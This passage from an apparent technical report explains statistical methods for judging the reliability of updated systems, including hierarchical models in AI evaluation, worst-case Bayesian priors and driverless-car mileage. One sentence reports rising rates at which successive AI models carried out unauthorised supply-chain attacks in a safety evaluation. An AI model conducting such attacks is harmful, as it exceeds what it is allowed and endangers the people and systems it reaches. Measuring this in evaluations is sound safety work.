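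Littlewood and Wright also examined a simpler family, in which some products are perfect and the rest all fail at one known rate, such as 1 in 100,000. A million clean demands on the current product multiply the odds that it is perfect by about 22,000, and further clean demands raise them without limit. Evidence from earlier products has a limited effect. If every share of perfect products in the family is equally likely beforehand, even conclusive proof that three earlier products were perfect multiplies the odds by only four. Earlier demands would be as informative as the product's own only for someone already certain that either every product in the family was perfect or none was, a belief that Littlewood and Wright call rather absurd.

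All of these results depend on the prior, and Littlewood and Wright don't claim that their examples are very realistic. They say they prefer caution and would regard changes to the model that produced much more confidence "with suspicion". Their comparison is still useful to anyone who relies on a supplier's good history, because the supplier would have to state and defend a prior that justifies the confidence.

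### Borrowing in clinical trials

Medical statisticians use the two-level model to design new trials, such as the secukinumab trial described in the previous section, treating each earlier trial as a member of the family. This borrowing lets researchers give fewer patients a placebo, but it can mislead them if the new patients differ from the earlier ones.

Suppose 30% of 1,000 earlier patients improved on a placebo, and the trials varied enough that those patients count as much as 100 new ones. A new trial gives a drug to 200 patients and a placebo to 100. The researchers will claim that the drug works if the probability that it beats the placebo exceeds 97.5%. If the drug raises the share of patients who improve from 30% to 42%, they will detect this about 55% of the time without using the earlier data and 74% with it.

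Now suppose the drug does nothing, but about 40% of patients in both new groups improve anyway, perhaps because they are less ill than the earlier patients. The researchers blend the placebo result with the old 30% and get 35%, so the drug seems to help by 5 points. The table shows how often they would wrongly claim an effect, based on a bell-curve approximation.

| Use of the 1,000 earlier patients | 30% of new patients improve | 40% improve | 60% improve |
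|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Count them as 100 | 1% | 15% | 89% |
| Count them as 100, mixed equally with a vague prior | 1% | 7% | 3% |
| Count them all | 2% | 69% | Nearly 100% |

Discounting the old patients limits the damage when the disagreement is moderate but gives little protection when it is extreme. The mixture, often called a robust mixture prior, handles extreme disagreement well, as it did in the previous section. It performs worst when the gap is 10 to 15 points, which is large enough to bias the comparison but too small to detect reliably with 100 placebo patients.

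Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on how likely the disagreement is. A worth of 100 patients corresponds to a τ of about 4.6 points, so if the model is right, a rise of 10 points or more should happen in only about 1.5% of trials. But the 1.5% depends on the assumption that the rates follow a bell curve and on an estimate of τ, which usually comes from a few trials.

### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

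AI testers have begun to use the same kind of model, mostly to combine tasks or prompts rather than versions. The idea is older than current AI models. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) compared the accuracy of two classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) on many data sets. It found that analysing all the data sets together gave a lower estimation error than averaging the results on each one separately. The error is lower because the joint analysis pulls extreme results towards the average, as we do when we estimate 1.4% rather than 0% for a sixth version with no failures in 50 trials.

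*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a general framework of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. Advanced evaluations are expensive and often nested, with repeated runs inside tasks and tasks inside broader areas. A hierarchical model gives each level its own spread, so that a hundred runs of one task don't count as a hundred tasks. The institute's *HiBayES* software fits such models to the logs of Inspect, a program for running AI evaluations. For our problem, we would add the version as another level and read τ from its spread.

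Partial pooling helps most when data are scarce. *DEPART* (2026) compares how well language models perform in different languages, and many of its language-benchmark pairs had only one trial. One trial is too few to estimate a failure rate, but a model that shares information across languages and benchmarks can give a rough estimate for each pair.

Analysts can also check whether pooling improves predictions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of whether AI models helped beginners with laboratory tasks. The researchers compared statistical models that treated the five tasks separately with ones that partially pooled them, using cross-validation, which estimates how well a model predicts results left out of the fitting. They preferred a partially pooled model that also allowed for differences in skill between participants.

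We can check versions the same way, by predicting each version's failure rate from the others. This works badly for the version that failed 4% of the time, because the other four average 1.5% and vary so little that 4% is more than five standard errors above the prediction. A distribution that allows for occasional bad releases would fit these records better than a bell curve, but five versions are too few to estimate how often bad releases occur.

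With so few groups, the prior for τ also affects the answer. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of how well language models' judgements match the results people want, uses a common default, a half-t distribution with a scale of 2.5, which rules out negative values and allows large ones. The researchers had standardised their data, and a second method without priors gave similar results. But on the log-odds scale, a τ of 2.5 would mean a typical version's odds of failure are 12 times higher or lower than those in the middle of the family. Someone with five versions should choose a prior that reflects how much updates usually change the failure rate and check how much the estimate changes with a different prior.

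Simpler methods can then use the result. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian way to score language models that starts from imagined counts and lets testers reuse earlier evidence when justified. For results that are either right or wrong, its prior is the Beta distribution. We can use the two-level model to set the size of the imagined counts. For our sixth version, they should be 2.4 failures in 120 trials rather than 1,000 in 50,000.

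### When the versions show a trend

The two-level model ignores the order of the versions. If our five rates had come in the order 4%, 2%, 1.5%, 1.5% and 1%, the average would still be 2%, τ 1.2 points and the forecast for the sixth version 2%. Most people would expect a lower rate. A straight line fitted to the log-odds of these rates predicts about 0.7%.

A simple test is to calculate how often chance would produce such an orderly sequence. Five rates, two of them equal, can appear in 60 different orders. Only one of these never rises and only one never falls, so if the order were random, the rates would move in a single direction 2 times in 60, or 3.3% of the time. In the order we started with, a straight line fitted to the rates rises by 0.3 points per version, but the p-value for this slope is 0.50, so there is no sign of a trend.

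The test needs several versions because four different rates steadily rise or steadily fall by chance 8.3% of the time, and three do so a third of the time. In AISI's test of unauthorised supply-chain attacks, the rates for three successive OpenAI models were 0%, 6.3% and 29.2%. The differences between the models are large, but their order alone is weak evidence that the next model will be worse. The two-level model would still give a poor forecast, because an average of 11.8% doesn't reflect what people know about why newer models can carry out more of these attacks.

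Rates can also drift without a steady direction, so that each version resembles the one before it more than it resembles older ones. We can check for this by dividing the average squared difference between neighbouring versions by the variance of the rates. If the order doesn't matter, this ratio should be about 2. In the original order, the differences are 1, 0.5, 2.5 and 2.5 points and the ratio is 2.5, so neighbours are no more alike than other pairs. In the falling order the ratio is only 0.8, so neighbours are more alike and the latest version deserves more weight than the older ones, as in the forgetting rules of the previous section.

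Sometimes the difference between groups has a known cause, which we can include in the model instead of treating the difference as random. The National Academies give the example of vehicle parts that fail about twice as often in field trials as in development tests. If the ratio is similar for many parts, engineers can use it to convert one kind of record into the other. If each major release of a program has likewise failed about twice as often as the minor release before it, a tester should adjust for this before calculating τ. Otherwise the predictable difference will inflate τ, and the tester will discount the old records too heavily.

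Littlewood and Wright chose not to assume that later products are more reliable, and they called this conservative. It is conservative only if products do improve. If each version has been worse than the last, treating the versions as exchangeable makes the forecast for the next one too optimistic.

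## What can be claimed for a version believed to be better?

The discounts in the last two sections treat an update as equally likely to raise or lower the failure rate. But developers usually release an update because they think it is an improvement, and they can often name the fault they repaired. We may ask for far more new trials than we need if we ignore that knowledge, but trusting it too easily could lead us to approve a version that fails more often than the one it replaces.

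### Credit for a repair

Suppose a system fails 20 times in 2,000 trials, and the developers trace 12 of those failures to a single fault. They repair it, and similar repairs in the past have removed about 80% of the failures each fault caused. In another 2,000 trials we would expect 2.4 failures from the repaired fault and 8 from everything else, or 10.4 in total, so the estimated failure rate falls from 1% to 0.52%.

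Engineers call the 80% a fix effectiveness factor. *MIL HDBK 189C*, the US military's handbook on reliability growth, has a section on it. *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference*, a guide from the reliability software company ReliaSoft, says that a repair rarely eliminates a cause of failure completely, and that causes testing has not revealed keep producing failures as before.

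With a factor of 50% the estimate would be 0.70%, and with 100% it would be 0.40%. Twenty new trials are too few to show which estimate is right.

Repairing rare faults should lower the estimate by less than this arithmetic suggests. Suppose the other 8 failures came from eight different faults, and the developers repair all eight perfectly. Subtracting those failures leaves 2.4, or 0.12%. But because eight faults each appeared once in 2,000 trials, Good's estimate from the section on updates puts the failure rate from unseen faults at 8 in 2,000, or 0.4%. Adding this to 0.12% gives 0.52% again, so the eight repairs haven't lowered the estimate. A fault that appears once in so many trials is usually one of many rare faults, most of which happened not to appear.

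Edward Adams of IBM published data in 1984 showing that most software faults rarely cause failures. About a third of the faults he studied would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use on one machine. A program with 1,000 such faults would fail about once in five years, and repairing one of them would lower its failure rate by a thousandth. Even a small chance that the repair introduces a fault that causes failures more often can outweigh that gain.

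### Models of steady improvement

If developers make a repair after every failure, they produce many versions with few trials of each. Reliability-growth models therefore fit a trend to the whole series. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes an early form, Duane's postulate, in which total failures divided by total testing time follows a roughly straight line when plotted against testing time on logarithmic scales.

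The Crow-AMSAA model turns this pattern into a probability model. JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026), the manual for a statistics program, gives the failure rate at time t as

λβt^(β − 1),

where λ sets the scale and β the rate of growth. If β is below 1, the failure rate falls as testing continues. The expected number of failures up to time t is λt^β, so the current rate is β times the average rate so far.

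Suppose 10 of our 20 failures came in the first 500 trials and the other 10 in the next 1,500. Quadrupling the number of trials doubled the number of failures, so β is 0.5. The average failure rate is 1%, but the estimated current rate is 0.5%. According to ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, the model assumes that the rate stays at its current value if the improvements stop. With only 20 failures, a 95% range for the current rate is roughly 0.3% to 0.9%.

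The Crow-AMSAA curve is smooth, so it cannot represent a single bad repair. Littlewood and Verrall (1973), in *A Bayesian Reliability Growth Model for Computer Software*, treat the effect of each repair as uncertain. After each repair, their model draws the program's new failure rate from a probability distribution, and these distributions shift towards lower rates as repairs continue. Any one repair can still raise the failure rate. If the expected rate falls from 1% to 0.8% and both rates come from exponential distributions, the new rate is higher than the old one 44% of the time. The model uses only the times between failures, not the program's internal structure.

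A trend is weak evidence about the latest version, even when the model fits the data well. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that a system can improve overall without every update improving it. If the last update greatly increased the failure rate, a growth model's forecast stays the same until the next failure. They consider growth models useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a system is safe.

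### The least favourable prior

Some regulators accept arguments about improvement without requiring numbers. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for a medical device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway rules require that any change leave safety at least as good as before. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out what such a claim can support. Let p₀ be the old version's true failure rate, p₁ the new version's, and c an assessor's confidence that p₁ is no higher than p₀.

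We can know that c is 90% without knowing how much lower p₁ may be, or how much higher if the assessor is wrong. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior for both rates together, which few people could justify. Littlewood and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The analyst then finds the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs, which is the one that gives the highest expected failure rate after the new trials, and reports that rate.

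Suppose we know that p₀ is 1%, and c is 90%. Before any new trials, the least favourable prior gives a 90% probability that the new version is exactly as bad as the old one and a 10% probability that it fails every time. The expected failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%.

A single success rules out a version that always fails. After n trials without a failure, the remaining 10% does the most damage at some intermediate rate z, low enough for the version to have passed the trials but high enough to matter. The expected rate is then

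S = [c × p₀(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − c) × z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [c(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − z)ⁿ].

S is largest when z is (1 + nS)/(n + 1), or roughly S + 1/n. After 20 trials without a failure, z is 5.9% and S is 1.19%. Even 20 such trials rule out most of the really bad possibilities.

Even if c is 100%, more clean trials can't bring S below 1%, because "no worse" includes "exactly as bad" and the assessor has not ruled out a new version that fails 1% of the time.

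We rarely know p₀ exactly, so Littlewood and colleagues next suppose that the assessor is 99% sure that p₀ is at most 0.1%. In the worst case, the 1% doubt about the old version and the doubt about the improvement never overlap, so they add up. With c at 90%, the chance that both beliefs are true may be as low as 89%. The table shows the worst-case expected failure rate:

| Clean trials of the new version | c = 90% | c = 99% | c = 100% |
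|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

The figures soon level off near 0.1%. To support a lower rate, the assessor has to state how good the old version might be. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it has no faults. With c at 90%, there is at least a 40% chance that both versions are perfect, and 10,000 failure-free trials bring the expected failure rate down to 0.0037%. If the chance that the old version is perfect is 95%, the same trials bring the rate down to 0.0006%.

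An assessor may also have a full distribution for p₀. Littlewood and colleagues use a Beta distribution with parameters 0.9 and 900, which has a mean of about 100 failures in 100,000 trials. The last column below shows the ordinary calculation, which uses this distribution as the prior for the new version. All the figures are failures per 100,000 trials:

| Clean trials of the new version | Worst case, c = 90% | Worst case, c = 100% | Ordinary calculation |
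|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 | 23.7 | 13.8 | 8.3 |
| 100,000 | 11.4 | 2.63 | 0.89 |
| No limit | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |

With c at 90%, the expected rate never falls below 8.6. There is a 10% chance that the old version's failure rate is below 8.6, and the 10% chance that the new version is no better could coincide with exactly those cases. The new version might then be better only where the old one's failure rate was high.

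### Why a certain improvement makes the usual prior optimistic

If the new version is certainly no worse than the old one, judging it by the old version's distribution is cautious before any trials, when the ordinary and worst-case calculations agree, but can be too optimistic after clean trials. After 100,000 clean trials, the worst-case figure is 2.63 failures per 100,000, about three times the ordinary one.

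A simpler example shows why. Suppose the old version fails either 1 time in 100 or 1 time in 100,000, with equal probability. If the new version has the same two possible rates, 1,000 trials without a failure practically rule out the higher one, and the expected rate is about 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose the developers have improved the bad case, so that the new version fails 1 time in 1,000 where the old one would have failed 1 time in 100. The new version is never worse than the old one, but its bad case is harder to detect, because a version that fails 1 time in 1,000 passes 1,000 trials 37% of the time. After 1,000 trials without a failure, there is still a 27% chance that the new version has the higher rate, and its expected failure rate is 28 in 100,000.

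The same thing happens with the Beta distribution. There is a 95% chance that the old version's failure rate is above 3.6 in 100,000. The ordinary calculation spreads this 95% over higher rates, most of which 100,000 trials without a failure rule out. The least favourable prior puts the whole 95% at 3.6 in 100,000, and a version with that rate still has a 2.7% chance of passing all 100,000 trials.

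### After a failure

The new version has not failed so far. Safety engineers often require a system to pass a fixed number of trials. If it fails, they repair the fault and restart the count. Restarting is less cautious than keeping the old trials, including the failure, and assuming that the repair changed nothing. Salako and Muhammad (2025) recall this 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

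Suppose a tester starts from a uniform prior and wants a 99% probability that the next 46 trials will all succeed. This takes 4,602 trials without a failure. If the system fails on trial 1,000, the tester can restart and run another 4,602 clean trials, or keep the record and run 8,229 more, for a total of 9,229. Even if the failure comes on the last of the original 4,602 trials, keeping the record takes 4,627 more, which is 25 more than restarting. But restarting ignores the possibility that the failure is evidence of other faults as well as the one that caused it.

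Salako and Muhammad then replace the uniform prior with a collection of priors. The assessor states only the probability that p lies in each of several ranges, and the least favourable prior puts each range's probability at a single point. When they split the uniform prior into three ranges at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the required number of trials without failure rises from 4,602 to 46,861. If one failure occurs, the required number of trials rises from 9,229 to 52,320.

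The tenfold increase is partly due to the probabilities chosen for the example. The ranges keep the uniform prior's 99.99% probability that the system fails more than 1 time in 10,000, so the assessor starts out almost certain that the software is poor. An assessor with good evidence about the software's design would choose different probabilities and need fewer trials.

Sometimes no number of failure-free trials after a failure is enough to support a claim. The least favourable prior puts all the probability of the lowest range on a failure rate of zero, and a single failure rules that out because a perfect program can't fail. The upper end of the second range then limits what the assessor can claim. In the example, the claim about the next 46 trials requires that upper end to be no higher than about 2.2 in 10,000. A chance that the software is perfect is therefore very useful until the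 first failure, but doesn't help after it. To claim anything then, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable even if it isn't perfect.

### Proven in use

A long record can come from another version or from the same version in another place. Engineers call software "proven in use" if it has worked well in service elsewhere. IEC 61508 accepts such a record only if the system and conditions are identical. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (2021), Salako, Strigini and Zhao sympathise with the objection that this is too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant evidence.

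They extend the earlier method to changes of environment and ask what evidence could justify a high c. If a new product comes from a better development process, the belief is about such products in general, and this one may be unusually poor. If developers have repaired known faults, c should reflect how often similar repairs have made systems worse. If they have added an independent safety monitor, the new system should fail only where the old one would also have failed, unless the monitor itself causes failures.

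A difficult test can also justify a high c for ordinary use. In the earlier example of easy and hard requests, the old version failed 5.25% of the time when half the requests were hard, but only 1.45% when a tenth were. A tester who makes hard inputs more common than in real use can argue that the real failure rate will be no higher than the test rate. The argument fails if the tester is wrong about which inputs are hard, or if the test inputs of each kind don't resemble real ones.

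The designers of the Ariane 5 rocket reused the inertial platform, part of the guidance equipment, from Ariane 4. Littlewood and colleagues cite this as an example of mistakenly believing that a new environment is no more demanding than the old one. The first flight of Ariane 5 failed in 1996, although the reused software had a good record.

Putting a number on c is harder than listing reasons for it, and Littlewood and colleagues know of no one who has done it. For a repair, they suggest a cautious 50%, since programmers improve a program more often than they make it worse. But with the Beta distribution above, a c of 50% would raise the floor from 8.6 failures per 100,000 to about 66, the median of the old version's distribution.

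### Miles driven under earlier software

Driverless cars have very low target failure rates and are updated often. Zhao and colleagues treat each mile as a trial and a fatal accident as a failure. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 such failures per 100 million miles in 2013. Under the zero-failure rule, a driverless car would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse than human drivers.

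A strong prior belief reduces the number of clean miles needed. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the car meets a design target 100 times lower than the human rate, perhaps because a simple, well-checked safety system can always bring it to a stop. In the least favourable prior, the other 10% lies just above the human rate. The odds in favour of the car start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence. The clean miles needed are ln(19/9), or 0.75, divided by the difference between the two rates, which comes to 69 million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million.

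Suppose the car has driven those 69 million miles and the company then updates its software. The number of clean miles that the new version has to drive depends on the confidence that it is no worse:

| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | more than 170 million |

With 99% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, the least favourable prior has three cases. There is an 89% probability that both versions meet the design target, a 10% probability that both are just above the human rate, and a 1% probability that the old version was almost perfect but the new one is just above the human rate. Miles driven by the old version are evidence against the second case but not the third, so only miles driven by the new version can reduce the probability of the third. At 80% confidence, the third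 case starts with a probability of 20% instead of 1%.

With 80% confidence in an improvement, the new version needs more testing than the 69 million miles that the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had a direct 90% belief that the old version met its target, but has that support for the new version only through the comparison. If the same evidence directly supports a 90% belief in the new version, the assessor can start afresh and require 69 million miles.

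Confidence also falls over a series of updates. If each of 20 updates is 99% likely to leave the failure rate no worse, the chance that the latest version is no worse than the first may be as low as 80%. The company would then need to drive more than 170 million miles with its newest software, which it will probably replace long before then.

Public mileage totals avoid this problem by including the miles driven by every version. Zhao and colleagues report that Waymo, a driverless-car company, had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020, and note that companies update their cars during road testing. They accept a constant failure rate as a first approximation if a separate safety system, which the updates don't change, prevents most accidents. Even then, changes to the driving software alter the kinds of mistake the safety system has to catch. Without an argument like the one about the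 safety system, a company that counts every mile in full assumes that its updates didn't affect the failure rate.

At 20 million miles, including or excluding the miles driven by earlier versions made little difference to the evidence on fatal accidents. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had an 80% chance of driving that far without a death, so even the full total was weak evidence of safety. The choice matters more as mileage grows, and for less serious crashes, which are common enough to show a difference between versions.

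A very long clean record for the old version can increase the number of new miles that the worst-case calculation requires. With 99% confidence in the update, Zhao and colleagues' formula requires no new miles if the old version has driven between about 93 million and 14 billion clean miles. Beyond 14 billion, it requires new miles again, and the number grows without limit. Such a long record makes it more likely that the old version was almost perfect, and under the least favourable prior, the new version is too dangerous in that case. They call this the "too good to be true" case.

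Companies also publish how often a safety driver or the car itself switches off the automatic driving, which is called a disengagement. Disengagements are much more common than accidents, so their trend is easier to measure. Zhao and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's figures and improved the forecasts by correcting for past errors. But they advise against using the trend as a measure of safety. A nervous driver may take over unnecessarily, and an inattentive one may miss a real danger. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and react less often, so disengagements could fall faster than accidents. A company judged on disengagements also has a reason to reduce them even when that doesn't make the car safer.

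### What caution costs

Littlewood and colleagues accept that their estimates may be too pessimistic for a practical safety argument, and that an assessor may have to use a more optimistic model. Whether that is necessary depends largely on the failure rate that the new version has to meet.

Suppose the old version is known to fail 0.1% of the time, and c is 90%. A less cautious assessor might assign the remaining 10% to a failure rate three times the old one, rather than to the worst possible rate. Before any trials, the expected failure rate is 0.12% under this assumption and 10.1% under the worst case. After 1,000 clean trials, they are 0.103% and 0.104%. The worst-case assumption therefore has little drawback if the new version only has to match the old one and can have a thousand trials first. It has a serious drawback if the new version has to be much better, or if nobody can test it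 before release. A rule based on the 10.1% would block almost every update, including repairs of known faults, and the old version would keep failing.

The least favourable prior may also be one that nobody believes. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a prior in which a new version is just bad enough to miss its target whenever the old one is excellent. In one of their examples, an assessor who ignores the old version needs 75.5 million clean trials of the new one, while an assessor who is 95% sure of an improvement needs even more if the old record is short. They recommend treating such results as a sign that the assessor may have left out a relevant belief or made a mistake. It helps if the assessor also believes that an improvement is equally likely however good the old version was. They warn against choosing a belief because it gives the most favourable result.

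A prior that is cautious for one question can give an optimistic answer to another. The prior that gives the highest expected failure rate is generally not the one that gives the lowest confidence that the rate is below a particular limit. Zhao and colleagues show that using either prior in place of the other makes a system look safer than the stated beliefs justify. An assessor who wants a worst-case answer therefore has to find the least favourable prior for each new question.

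Littlewood and colleagues suggest checking a more optimistic calculation against the worst-case one by asking what beliefs would make the two agree. Suppose someone uses the Beta distribution for the old version and claims 0.89 failures per 100,000 after 100,000 failure-free trials. No value of c supports this, since even c at 100% gives 2.63. But if the old version also has a 50% chance of having no faults, the worst-case figure for a nearly identical distribution is 0.38, even with c at 90%. Anyone defending the lower rate should therefore look for evidence that the old version may have no faults.
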